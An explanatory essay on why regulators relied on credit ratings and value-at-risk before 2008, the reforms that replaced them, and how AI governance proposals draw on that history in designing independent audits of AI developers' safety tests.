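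Most of the other banks were just as optimistic. One called the risk of a national decline in house prices "remote" in December 2005, because prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. Another bank's analysts objected that this was true only before adjusting for inflation. A third reported signs of "stabilization" every month from December 2006 to March 2007, while prices were falling.

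But not everyone shared the belief. The hedge fund manager John Paulson, who had never traded mortgages, made $15 billion by betting against subprime securities. According to Foote and colleagues, he relied on a simple chart of house prices after inflation, which any supervisor could have drawn. Prices had grown 1.4% a year from 1975 to 2000 and then shot up, and he concluded that they would have to fall by almost 40% to return to trend. Economists, including some at the Federal Reserve, also argued openly about whether houses were overvalued. Two wrote in the New York Fed's journal in 2004 that prices looked reasonable, while Joshua Gallin, at the Federal Reserve Board, was among the pessimists.

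Foote and colleagues think that the optimism was an ordinary bubble, like the ones in Dutch tulips in the 1630s and technology stocks in the 1990s, which needed neither securitization nor credit ratings. This is a fair objection to blaming the ratings for the rise in house prices, but a weaker one to the claim that ratings hid how much a few large firms stood to lose when prices fell.

### How securitization staff bought their own homes

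Analysts' reports are an imperfect guide to what the analysts believed. Deborah Lucas, an economist who discussed the paper by Gerardi and colleagues, pointed out that banks use research reports as a sales tool. An analyst who predicted a crash would in effect have been telling clients not to buy the bank's mortgage securities.

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) studied the property records of people who worked in securitization, because people have less reason to deceive themselves when they buy a home. They drew 400 mid-level managers from the attendee list of the industry's largest conference in 2006, leaving out those who dealt in other kinds of debt, such as credit cards. They compared them with 400 analysts of company shares, who often worked for similar firms, and 400 lawyers who did not practise real estate law. Securitization staff who expected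 a crash should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more.

| Transactions per 100 homeowners in 2005 | Securitization staff | Share analysts | Lawyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

After adjusting for age and whether people already owned several homes, Cheng and colleagues estimated that securitization staff made about seven more home purchases per 100 homeowners than share analysts did. The gap with lawyers was smaller and not statistically significant. Securitization staff were especially keen to buy in Southern California, where the boom was bigger than in New York, although the comparison with share analysts there rests on only 52 people. Over the whole decade, securitization staff's housing investments did significantly worse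 than those of the analysts and lawyers.

Higher pay may explain some of the purchases. Among the home buyers whose income Cheng and colleagues could trace, the average for securitization staff rose from about $246,000 before the boom to $339,000 during it. But the researchers found little sign that these staff bought more cautiously relative to their incomes, as people would if they expected their bonuses to disappear. They could not see the rest of each household's finances, so they could not rule out that some staff had hedged against a fall in house prices, although that is hard to do.

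The results are strong evidence that these managers did not know a crash was coming, but weaker evidence about whether they thought subprime securities were safe. In Lehman's pessimistic scenario, a pool of subprime loans lost 11.1% of its value when house prices stayed flat for three years. Someone who expected flat prices could therefore sensibly have bought a holiday home but avoided BBB mortgage bonds.

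### Incentives and misreported loans

In a third group of explanations, the cause was incentives or deliberate risk-taking rather than shared tools or beliefs. Calomiris (2008) argued that asset managers made investments that looked unwise even at the time, mainly because their interests differed from their clients'. Credit Slips' *Why Housing?* (2012), a summary of a paper on the housing bubble, blames the move to private-label securities, which let intermediaries exploit gaps in investors' information for short-term gain. Lucas thought that many investors had recognized the risk and taken it deliberately. As evidence, she noted that by 2004 the extra yield on risky corporate debt had fallen to less than half its historical average, even as companies issued much more of it.

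Cheng and colleagues cite 11 studies as evidence that securitization led lenders to screen subprime borrowers less carefully. These include work by Piskorski, Seru and Witkin on loans whose quality sellers had misreported to investors, and by Agarwal and Ben-David on how loan officers behave when their pay depends on how much they lend. Gerardi and colleagues themselves found that borrowers' debts had risen relative to the value of their homes, and that the data investors used partly hid this rise. Their model left 37% of foreclosures on the 2005 loans unexplained, and they accepted that a hidden decline in lending standards might be one reason.

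Foote and colleagues replied that buyers who suspect a seller of hiding defects normally offer less or walk away, as they would with a used car whose mileage they could not check. Issuers told investors that many borrowers had not documented their incomes, and investors bought the bonds anyway. The distribution of losses also fits poorly with the claim that insiders cheated outsiders. Six of the ten firms with the largest subprime losses as of June 2008 owned companies that made subprime loans, and executives at Bear Stearns had put their own money into the two hedge funds that collapsed in 2007.

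This answers the claim that Wall Street firms as a whole knowingly sold bad securities to others. It does not fully answer the claim about pay, because a trader can keep a 2005 bonus even if the firm fails in 2008. The home purchases suggest that few traders were so cynical, but incentives and beliefs can also reinforce each other, since a manager whose bonus depends on the next CDO has little reason to look for evidence against it.

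Misreporting also weakens the case for independent tools. If the agencies and a supervisor both used loan data that overstated borrowers' credit quality, a separate model would have repeated some of the agencies' errors. Only someone who checked a sample of loan files could have corrected the shared data.

Widespread optimism is also a poor excuse for supervisors, whose job was to guard against private firms' errors. A short response to Foote and colleagues in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that other people's bad judgment "does not absolve mortgage regulators from blame". According to VHFA, Vermont's housing finance agency, Foote and colleagues recommended that financial institutions be able to survive a serious shock, such as a 20% fall in house prices, without running short of cash. A rule like that would protect a bank even if everyone who wrote it expected prices to rise.

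### A run on short-term funding

Optimism and bad ratings do not fully explain why prices fell for bonds unrelated to home loans. In *The Panic of 2007* (Gorton 2008), written while the crisis was still under way, the economist Gary Gorton first asked how trouble with subprime mortgages had become a general panic. He set out his answer for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in *Questions and Answers about the Financial Crisis* (Gorton 2010).

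Gorton's answer centres on repo, a form of short-term borrowing in which a firm sells a bond for cash and agrees to buy it back soon at a slightly higher price. The bond serves as collateral. An excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *What happened in the shadow banking market?* (2010) explains that foreign investors, derivatives traders and settlement systems also wanted Treasury bonds, the obvious choice of collateral. Much of the repo market therefore used securitized bonds. In Gorton's account, lenders became afraid in 2007 because they did not know which firms held the bad subprime risks, and many refused to renew their loans. Firms then had to sell whatever they could, which pushed down the prices of good bonds as well as bad ones.

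This can happen quickly. A hypothetical firm owns $100 billion of bonds, bought with $95 billion borrowed against them and $5 billion of its own money. Lenders then decide to advance only $80 for every $100 of bonds. The firm's $5 billion can now support only $25 billion of bonds, so unless it finds more cash it has to sell the other $75 billion, even though none of the bonds has missed a payment.

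Gorton's theory fits the last week of Bear Stearns, when lenders refused even good collateral. It also helps explain why AAA mortgage bonds that eventually repaid nearly everything lost so much of their market price. The theory explains less about the firms with the largest CDO positions. Many AAA CDO tranches never recovered, and UBS would have suffered heavy losses on its super-senior tranches even if every lender had stayed calm. The run seems to have spread and enlarged a crisis that began with real losses at particular firms.

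The run also showed that regulators shared a second mistaken belief, that lenders would still accept good collateral in a crisis. Better forecasts of house prices would not have corrected this belief. But lenders panicked partly because they could not tell who held the losses, and supervisors with complete lists of CDO positions would at least have known where to look for them.

### What other countries can show

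Other countries had different supervisors and rules, although their housing markets also differed, which limits the comparison.

Britain had a single regulator, the Financial Services Authority, for banks, securities firms and insurers, yet the government still had to rescue Northern Rock and Royal Bank of Scotland. Merging the agencies evidently did not prevent the common error. But British banks also used credit ratings and VaR, so their failures do not show whether shared tools or shared beliefs caused it.

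Switzerland is a more informative case because UBS lost its money on American home loans. A Swiss supervisor had little reason to hold a strong opinion of its own about those loans, and got one from the AAA ratings. This looks more like a failure of shared tools than of shared beliefs, though UBS's own researchers shared the American optimism about AAA securities. Credit Suisse, the other big Swiss bank, had the same supervisor and got through 2008 without government capital, so the choices of individual banks mattered too.

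Canada limited its banks' total assets to a fixed multiple of their capital, regardless of the assets' ratings, and none of its banks failed. But Canadian house prices fell only briefly, so lenders' and supervisors' beliefs about a long decline were never tested, and the banks' survival does not prove that a simple cap works, as is often claimed. The cap also did not keep Canadian banks out of American mortgage securities, on which one of them, CIBC, lost heavily.

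Spain provides the best case for shared beliefs, because its central bank used different tools and its banks still lent too much against property. The central bank discouraged off-balance-sheet vehicles and made banks build up extra reserves in good years, and Spanish lenders depended much less on complex securities. The reserves may have delayed the damage, but in 2012 Spain had to ask its European partners for help in recapitalizing its banks. The economist Paul Krugman told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that large inflows of foreign capital had financed the housing bubbles in Spain, Ireland and the Baltic states as well as the American one.

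### Observations that separate the two explanations

The most useful evidence would come from people who shared a view of house prices but used different tools, and one such comparison exists. In September 2005 S&P tested mortgage securities against a scenario in which house prices fell 30% for half of the loans and 10% for the other half. It forecast losses of 5.8% on subprime loans and concluded that no investment-grade tranche would be downgraded. One of the five banks ran the same scenario and got losses more than twice as large. Beliefs about house prices cannot explain the difference, because both forecasts assumed the same fall.

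Lucas doubted that S&P had misjudged how individual borrowers would respond to falling prices. She thought it more likely that the agencies had underestimated how much defaults would cluster. That error could explain their confidence in senior tranches, but not why two firms expected such different total losses from the same scenario.

For CDOs, Lehman's own probabilities are enough to show that the tools failed. The bank gave a 5% chance to the meltdown scenario, in which a subprime pool would lose 17.1%. Cordell and colleagues found that the average BBB subprime bond was worthless once pool losses reached 8%, and a CDO made of those bonds would have failed too. Fitch's default rate for an AAA CDO tranche was 0.02% a year, or about 0.1% over five years, so Lehman's forecast implied a default risk at least 50 times the AAA rate. Losses also passed 8% in the flat-price scenario, which Lehman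 gave another 15% chance. A supervisor could have accepted Lehman's optimistic forecast in full and still refused to treat these CDO tranches as AAA.

Apparently nobody combined the two calculations at the time. Foote and colleagues point out that mortgage analysts and CDO analysts used separate methods, even at the same firm. At UBS, mortgage analysts published reports showing that even a small decline in house prices would wipe out BBB bonds, while the bank was investing heavily in CDOs made from such bonds. Among AAA securities issued in 2006, fewer than 10% of mortgage bonds lost money for investors, compared with about 90% of CDO tranches.

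Faulty ratings cannot have caused losses on assets that nobody rated, such as the loans that banks kept on their own books. Washington Mutual kept many of its worst loans, and Spanish banks did much the same. Shared optimism is a likely explanation for those losses, though weak supervision could have had the same result. The evidence therefore favours shared tools as the cause of the CDO losses, and shared optimism as a cause of the reckless lending behind them.

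Supervisors' own beliefs are much less clear, because the studies by Gerardi, Foote, Cheng and their colleagues are about bankers and investors. The missing evidence is a record, for each agency before 2007, of the house-price scenarios its staff considered and the losses they expected on each kind of security. If examiners had considered flat or falling prices and still accepted AAA CDOs, the tools would be mainly at fault. If they had modelled the loans themselves but assumed that prices would rise, independent tools would have made little difference. The FDIC made a separate estimate of Washington Mutual's losses, but it did so in 2008, when house prices were already falling, so the estimate does not settle the question.

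## What replaced ratings and value-at-risk after 2008

Even Lehman's optimistic house-price forecast implied that many AAA CDO tranches were unsafe, so supervisors had good reason to replace the credit ratings and risk models that had hidden this. They changed nearly all of them after 2008. Some of the new measures gave supervisors a separate view of risk, while others were new common inputs, so an error in one could affect everyone who used it at the same time.

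### Section 939A

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, reproduced in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 2B*, gave each federal agency a year to find every rule that relied on credit ratings. The agency then had to replace those references with a standard of creditworthiness it considered appropriate. Most of Dodd-Frank added rules and oversight, but Mollengarden points out in *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self-Reliance* that this section removed text. The Federal Reserve alone found 46 references to ratings, according to UNSW's *Federal Reserve Board Report to Congress on Credit Ratings*.

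The section also required the agencies to seek uniform standards as far as feasible, so Congress was removing one shared input and asking for another to replace it.

For bond purchases, regulators mostly made firms judge credit risk themselves again. Since 2013 a national bank has had to decide for itself whether a bond's issuer can meet its commitments. This ended the reliance on ratings that began with the OCC's 1936 ruling. The SEC (2014) removed ratings from its financial rules for broker-dealers, and a firm that wants a smaller haircut now applies its own written procedures for assessing credit risk. The SEC did not finish removing ratings until 2023, when it changed Regulation M, which restricts trading around securities offerings. It replaced the ratings with a test that uses credit risk models. Lizarraga (2023), an SEC commissioner, said the test was designed to minimise evasion and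 manipulation.

When thousands of firms assess bonds themselves, their mistakes are less likely to coincide. But a firm that wants to buy a bond has an incentive to assess it favourably, and it may still consult the agencies' ratings.

Ratings were harder to replace in bank capital rules, because supervisors wanted a number that a bank could not choose for itself. HousingWire's *Dodd-Frank ban on ratings delays U.S. implementing Basel rule* described how a 24-line section of the 848-page Dodd-Frank Act delayed US adoption of new international capital standards for securitizations in the trading book. Those standards, which the Basel Committee had approved in 2009, relied on ratings.

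### One formula for every bank

The bank regulators' answer was the simplified supervisory formula approach, which they introduced in 2012 and 2013. It calculates a tranche's risk weight from the loans behind it and the tranche's place in the order of losses. The FDIC's version is eCFR's *§ 324.43 Simplified supervisory formula approach (SSFA) and the gross-up approach*. It uses five inputs:

- K_G is the capital that a bank would need if it held the underlying loans directly, as a share of their value.
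- W is the share of the loans in serious trouble, such as those at least 90 days behind on payments.
- A is the level of losses at which the tranche starts to lose money.
- D is the level at which the tranche is worthless.
- p is a number set by the regulators. It is 0.5 for an ordinary securitization and 1.5 for a securitization of other securitizations, such as a CDO.

The bank first adjusts the capital figure for troubled loans:

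K_A = (1 − W) × K_G + 0.5 × W.

Any part of a tranche that would absorb losses below K_A gets a risk weight of 1,250%. Since 1,250% × 8% = 100%, the bank needs a dollar of capital for each dollar it holds there. For a tranche that lies wholly above K_A, the formula is

K = (e^(a × u) − e^(a × l)) / (a × (u − l)),

where a = −1/(p × K_A), u = D − K_A and l = A − K_A. The risk weight is K × 1,250%, but never less than 20%. A tranche that straddles K_A gets a weighted average of the two treatments. In effect, the charge is highest at the bottom of the pool and declines with distance from K_A, and a larger p makes it decline more slowly.

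For a pool of loans with a 100% risk weight, K_G is 0.08. If no loans are delinquent, K_A is also 0.08. For a senior tranche that covers losses from 20% to 100% of the pool, a is then −25, u is 0.92 and l is 0.12. K is 0.0025, which gives a risk weight of about 3%, so the 20% floor applies. If 20% of the loans are delinquent, K_A rises to 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.164, K rises to 0.066 and the risk weight rises to about 83%.

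| Loans seriously delinquent | Risk weight | Capital for $100 held | Risk weight if p were 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% (floor) | $1.60 | 28% |
| 10% | 27% | $2.12 | 100% |
| 20% | 83% | $6.61 | 204% |

The formula requires far more capital for CDOs than the 2001 table did. In the earlier example, a bank needed $1.28 million of capital under that table for an $80 million AAA tranche of a CDO made from BBB mortgage tranches. Each BBB tranche covered losses from 2% to 4% on home loans with a 50% risk weight. K_G for such loans is 4%, so the BBB tranches lie wholly below K_A and require a dollar of capital for each dollar held. The CDO's own K_G is therefore 100%, and the bank needs $80 million of capital for its $80 million tranche.

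That case is extreme because the BBB tranches start taking losses so early. If they covered losses from 5% to 8% instead, the same CDO tranche would have a risk weight of about 743%, or $59 of capital per $100. Even that much capital would not have covered the average loss on the senior AAA bonds of such CDOs from 2006 and 2007, but it would have made the business pointless for a bank.

The bank must also have recent data on the pool. If payments are monthly or quarterly, the data must be no more than 91 days old, according to the OCC's version in LegalFix's *§ 3.144*. A bank that cannot meet this standard must use a cruder method or hold a dollar of capital for each dollar of exposure. The 2001 rule let a bank use the 20% weight without such data.

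But the formula would have done less to restrain holdings of ordinary AAA mortgage securities. New loans are rarely delinquent, so in 2005 or 2006 W would have been low and most AAA tranches would have stayed at the 20% floor, the same weight the 2001 table gave them. The weight would have jumped only after borrowers stopped paying, which, like a wave of downgrades, would have raised the capital requirement when capital was scarce.

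All the federal bank agencies still share the formula. The Federal Reserve's text, eCFR's *§ 217.144 Simplified supervisory formula approach (SSFA)*, is nearly identical to the OCC's and the FDIC's. The regulator of farm lenders also uses the formula, in LegalFix's *§ 628.43*. The formula also applies to tranches a bank holds for trading, under LegalFix's *§ 3.211*. Dodd-Frank abolished the OTS, which had been one of the agencies.

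The formula is independent of the rating agencies, and anyone can inspect it, unlike an analyst's adjustment to a CDO rating. It is also a new common measure, so if the standard capital charge for home loans is too low, K_G is too low at every bank, and the error carries over to every tranche made from those loans.

Capital requirements can depend heavily on the choice of p. *Calibration of the CMA* (2022), a consultancy paper, reports that the Basel Committee's 2013 proposal set p at 1 in its standardised version. With that value, the senior tranche in the table would need about two and a half times as much capital once 20% of its loans were delinquent. American regulators proposed a higher p in 2023, according to a client briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown (2023). They later withdrew the plan, and their March 2026 proposals would keep p at 0.5, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators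 Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026).

### Stressed VaR and expected shortfall

For trading positions, the Basel Committee's first repair was stressed VaR, which it added in 2009. A bank still calculates VaR for its current positions, but it also recalculates it with prices from a year of severe losses, such as 2008, and needs capital for both results. Suppose its one-day VaR is $10 million on recent data and $25 million on the stressed year. Each figure is scaled to ten days and multiplied by 3. The old charge was therefore $95 million, and the stressed charge adds $237 million, for a total of $332 million. American banks have had to meet this requirement since 2013.

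Under the old rule, a calm market could shrink the whole capital requirement, a serious fault that stressed VaR corrects. But stressed VaR still depends on the bank's own model and on a past crisis. A bank that looked in 2006 for the worst year on record for AAA mortgage securities would not have found anything like 2008. Banks with similar portfolios will also tend to pick the same bad year, so stressed VaR may make their estimates more alike.

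Expected shortfall averages the worst losses, so it reflects their size, which VaR does not. In the earlier example of 500 hypothetical trading days, where the 1% VaR was $10 million, expected shortfall is $13.4 million, the average of the five worst losses. If the largest loss were $180 million, expected shortfall would rise to $45.8 million, while VaR would not change.

Expected shortfall also captures the risk of the tranche with a 0.9% chance of losing $100 million, whose 1% VaR was zero. Its expected shortfall is 0.9% × $100 million ÷ 1% = $90 million, so a bank could no longer treat the position as riskless. But someone still has to estimate the 0.9% probability. If the estimate comes from bank data that contain no failures of similar tranches, the expected shortfall is also zero.

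The Basel Committee adopted expected shortfall years ago, but American capital rules still used VaR in 2026. The March proposals would replace it, according to Orrick (2026), a law firm. The regulators would apply what Mondaq calls a "more restrictive hybrid approach" to the largest banks and to others with trading assets and liabilities of at least $5 billion or 10% of total assets. Expected shortfall summarizes a bank's estimates better than VaR does, but it does not independently check them.

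### The leverage ratio as a second limit

The largest banks must now meet a stricter supplementary leverage ratio as well as the leverage ratio that the FDIC had fought to keep before the crisis. The supplementary ratio also counts some off-balance-sheet commitments, so banks can no longer entirely exclude promises like Citigroup's liquidity puts.

The leverage ratio matters most for banks whose assets have low risk weights, because a 4% leverage requirement exceeds the 8% risk-based one whenever a bank's average risk weight is below 50%. The ratio doesn't depend on a forecast of house prices, so it is the most independent post-crisis measure. It is also the crudest, since it requires the same capital for a Treasury bond as for a subprime loan.

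Regulators relaxed the ratio because of that crudeness, arguing that a strict ratio discouraged banks from dealing in Treasury bonds, especially in volatile markets. Under a rule announced in November 2025, the supplementary requirement for the banking subsidiaries of the largest groups is at most 4%, down from 6%. Infobae's *Las autoridades de Estados Unidos aprueban la reforma de capital* (2026) reports the agencies' estimate that required Tier 1 capital would fall by less than 2% at the parent companies and more noticeably at some subsidiaries. Critics wanted to keep the larger cushion after the bank failures of 2023.

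The argument about Treasury bonds is reasonable, but the regulators could have left those bonds out of the calculation and kept the 6% requirement for everything else. By lowering it for all assets, they also weakened the check on other assets whose risk weights may be wrong.

### When supervisors made their own loss estimates

In early 2009 supervisors estimated losses at all the largest banks together, which they had not done before the crisis. The Federal Reserve led a stress test of 19 bank holding companies, with the OCC and FDIC taking part. Supervisors specified a recession in which house prices fell a further 22% in 2009, and asked each company to estimate its losses over two years.

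Supervisors compared the companies' estimates with their own ranges for each type of loan, including losses of 21% to 28% on subprime mortgages in the severe scenario, and adjusted estimates that looked too low. The published results showed combined losses of about $600 billion in that scenario. Ten of the companies needed a total of about $75 billion in additional capital.

This gave supervisors an independent check on what the banks' loans were worth, without relying on a rating agency. They compared banks' estimates with one another, so an unusually optimistic bank stood out. The choice of scenario was less independent, because every bank used the same one. The severe scenario assumed an unemployment rate of 8.9% for 2009, and the actual average was 9.3%, so even in the middle of a crisis supervisors had set one part of their worst case too low.

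The Federal Reserve turned the exercise into an annual test and now uses its own models to set part of each large bank's capital requirement. Banks complained that they could not see or challenge the models, and in December 2024 their trade groups sued. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 for new rules (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve (2026) says the changes will make the test more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile.

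The public can now comment each year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. From 2028 the Federal Reserve will average each bank's last two results. If a bank's losses would justify a buffer of 3% one year and 6% the next, it will need 4.5% in the second year. Banks with large trading books will face two market shocks a year instead of one, and the worse result will count. According to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, the Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially affecting their total.

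Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, warned that the test would lose credibility and no longer be an effective measure of whether the largest banks had enough capital. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, would stop using the test to set capital and keep it as a flexible way to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The banks' trade groups replied that public comment would make the models more accurate. They dropped their lawsuit on 3 December 2026 (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

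Outsiders who can examine the model may find errors that the Federal Reserve's staff missed, and such criticism is badly needed when a single official model covers all the large banks. But banks that know the model can buy assets whose losses it underestimates, as German banks did with generously rated bonds. The more successfully banks do this, the more of their holdings will be in assets that the model gets wrong.

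### The capital proposals of March 2026

On 19 March 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC proposed to rewrite most of the capital rules. The main proposal covers the largest banks and firms with substantial trading. A companion proposal, *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2026), would revise the standard risk weights that most other banks use. A third, from the Federal Reserve alone, concerns an extra requirement for the most important groups.

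The largest banks currently calculate their capital requirements twice, once with standard risk weights and once with methods that use their own models, and the stricter result applies. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026) explains that the proposed rules would drop the model-based calculation and use a single standardised one.

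This would end much of the reliance on banks' own models, which is a clear gain if banks skew those models in their own favour. It would also remove a second calculation that could reveal a risk the standard weights had missed. How much protection that calculation gave depends on how often it produced the higher figure for a good reason.

The proposals would also lower capital requirements. Holland & Knight gives the estimated reduction in the strictest form of capital as up to 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for regional banks and 7.8% for community banks. The agencies said in the OCC's *News Release 2026-16* (2026) that capital would remain substantially higher than before the financial crisis. The rules were still not final on 1 December, but Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a vote that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

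### Where ratings still set capital

Section 939A binds only American federal agencies. The law firm Chapman and Cutler notes that external ratings remain an important part of the Basel Committee's risk weights, which many countries follow. Under the Basel standard, the weight on a company's debt can range from 20% for the highest ratings to 150% for the lowest. The European Union told financial firms in 2013 not to rely mechanically on ratings, but kept them in its bank capital rules.

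An American bank and a European one may therefore need different amounts of capital for the same tranche. This difference may distort competition, but it also means that one inflated rating no longer reduces capital requirements everywhere.

State insurance regulators could also keep using ratings, but they made an exception for mortgage securities. In 2009 their national association hired the investment manager PIMCO to estimate losses on each residential mortgage bond that insurers held, and it later hired BlackRock to do the same for commercial mortgage bonds. The capital charge for each bond then depended on its expected loss relative to the value at which the insurer carried it.

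Suppose a bond with a face value of $100 is expected to repay $70, and the insurer has already written it down to $65. No further loss is expected, so the bond goes into the safest class. Under the 1997 capital factors, the insurer would need about 20 cents of capital, compared with $19.50 if it used a rating that put the bond near default. But if the bond repays only $50, the insurer loses $15.

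Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022) found in *Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry* that the reform had in effect removed the capital buffer against unexpected losses on mortgage securities, while leaving it in place for other bonds. Afterwards insurers were much more likely to keep a downgraded mortgage security than another kind of downgraded bond, especially if they were short of capital. The new estimates were independent of the rating agencies, yet insurers ended up with less protection, because even a good forecast of the average loss does not measure how far losses could exceed it. One contractor's estimates also now applied to every insurer that held the same bond.

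Insurers still use ratings for most other bonds. Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 152,000 securities got their regulatory grade from a rating in 2024. The NAIC accepts ratings from every NRSRO and usually converts them to its own grades automatically.

The main dispute is over private letter ratings, which an agency discloses only to whoever pays for them. Nearly half of life insurers' bonds are privately placed, according to *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook* (Rosanes, 2026). Life insurers held $478 billion of bonds with private ratings in 2025, roughly ten times as much as in 2018 and about 8% of the assets behind their ordinary policies. These figures come from *Market Knows Best* (Swedroe, 2026), which summarizes a working paper by Alejandro Drexler and Andy Polacek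 of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The industry says private ratings protect confidential information about borrowers, while critics suspect the ratings are inflated.

Higher yields on these bonds would not prove that their ratings are too generous, because investors also want compensation for a bond that is hard to sell. Drexler and Polacek therefore use later defaults to measure credit risk and the response of prices to trading volume to measure the difficulty of selling. They also study a change in 2021, when the association moved from six capital classes to 20. The change raised charges more for some insurers than for others, and those with the largest increases had the strongest reason to look for generous ratings. Investors could compare the public ratings of 2006 with those of other agencies, but they cannot see a private rating or the written reasoning that the agency generally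 gives the association's staff.

Insurance regulators have begun to use their own measures for the structures that failed in 2008. From the end of 2026, life insurers face new capital factors for CDOs and collateralized loan obligations, which are securitizations of company loans. Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026) describes an extra charge of $11.77 per $100 on some lower-rated tranches that make up 4% or less of a deal. A small increase in losses can take a thin tranche from untouched to worthless, as happened with BBB mortgage tranches. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) is still testing its assumptions about correlation.

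The association also plans to check the rating agencies themselves, a job no federal bank supervisor had before 2008. A framework drafted by the accounting firm PwC would focus on the ratings that most affect insurers' capital and on areas where the risk of a poor-quality rating is greatest. The association's working group hoped to complete the framework by the end of 2026.

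## Regulators that rely on AI developers' own tests

American insurance regulators plan to check the rating agencies they depend on. Governments face a similar task with artificial intelligence (AI), because much of the evidence about an AI model's dangers comes from tests that the model's developer designs, runs or pays for. One common test measures how well a model can break into a computer network. Several writers have compared developers' tests with the credit ratings of 2006, but they disagree about how to avoid the same failure.

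### Who produces the evidence

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and document the results. It also lets the AI Office, which supervises those developers, run its own evaluations. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to publish summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk and to state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it does not require them to hire any. A developer can therefore use the same tests to satisfy more than one government.

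Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, a legal study of firms that audit or certify AI, expects companies to hire auditors more often because of market pressure than because the law requires it. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, however, describes a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, that would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers, who would audit how a developer manages risk and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has already created a pilot scheme for up to five approved verifiers, whose certificates would help a company defend itself in court.

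When outsiders test a model, the developer usually keeps considerable control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically grant access to confidential information through individually negotiated contracts, and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five leading developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits.

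### What writers on AI take from finance

Hadfield and Clark (2023) proposed in *Regulatory Markets* that governments license private regulators and require AI developers to buy their services. The government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and each private regulator would find its own way to meet it. Developers could switch regulators, so the regulators would compete on cost. In theory they could not compete by being lenient, because a regulator that missed the government's target could lose its licence. The paper lists OpenAI among Hadfield's affiliations and Anthropic as Clark's, and the proposed system would cover both developers.

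Hadfield and Clark use the rating agencies as a warning about weak government oversight. They say the agencies failed in 2008 because the law shielded them from liability for mistakes and no government body formally oversaw them. That is close to the truth, since the SEC's registration system began only in 2007 and the SEC could not judge the agencies' methods. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments monitor private regulators' results and revoke their licences. They think this could be easier than direct regulation, because a government might have to watch five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

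Monitoring results works well for car accidents, which happen often enough to count, but poorly for rare disasters. UBS's VaR model would have passed such a test every year from 1998 to 2006.

Weil has a different objection. A government can notice that a private verifier is too lenient only if it has technical expertise and the independence to resist powerful companies, and a government with both would have much less reason to use private verifiers. A verifier that depends on developers for repeat business also has the same reason to be lenient as a rating agency that issuers pay.

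He would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay for the harm, so it should want an accurate assessment. His main example is Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation that fire insurers backed in 1894 because they lost money when electrical faults burned down buildings.

But many of the firms that misjudged CDOs, including AIG, UBS and the bond insurers Ambac and MBIA, also had their own money at stake. Weil accepts that bearing the risk is not enough unless the insurer has adequate capital, and that premiums are unlikely to reflect the most extreme risks. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 0.1% chance each year, so its expected annual cost is $1 billion. An insurer with $10 billion of capital cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $10 million. Weil would therefore keep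 public oversight of extreme risks and make insurers liable for false risk assessments.

The evaluators themselves could also be held liable. Partnoy and others have proposed making rating agencies strictly liable for errors, without proof of negligence, but with limits such as a cap on damages. Langenbucher argues that strict liability does not suit AI auditors and prefers accreditation, independence requirements and public disclosure of testing methods.

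Brundage and colleagues base their proposal on the auditing of company accounts. They want independent auditors to see confidential information about a developer's models, security and decisions. Policymakers would also create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that inspects American accounting firms, with the power to revoke accreditation. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. The paper's many authors include Weil and staff of organisations that test AI models and could gain work from the proposal.

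They also grade audits on four levels, by how much an outsider can rely on them. Current audits reach the first level at best, where the auditor still depends heavily on what the developer provides. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the developer, but nobody can yet perform an audit at either of the top two levels.

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests a separately governed fund whose administrator would choose, assign and pay the verifier. This would remove the most direct conflict of interest in the issuer-pays model, but it would not prevent honest errors, which were White's concern about ratings. If all the fund's verifiers used the same flawed test,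 they would all make the same mistake, even without pressure from a developer.

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compare nine auditing regimes and suggest that governments should run the most critical tests themselves. Two of the regimes are financial: audits of public companies' annual reports and monitoring of risk in securities products. The others include aircraft safety and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where the possible harm was severe or uncertain, the checks were expensive and the information was sensitive. Private auditors did most of the work on annual reports, where Stein and colleagues considered the potential harm relatively low and the checks easier.

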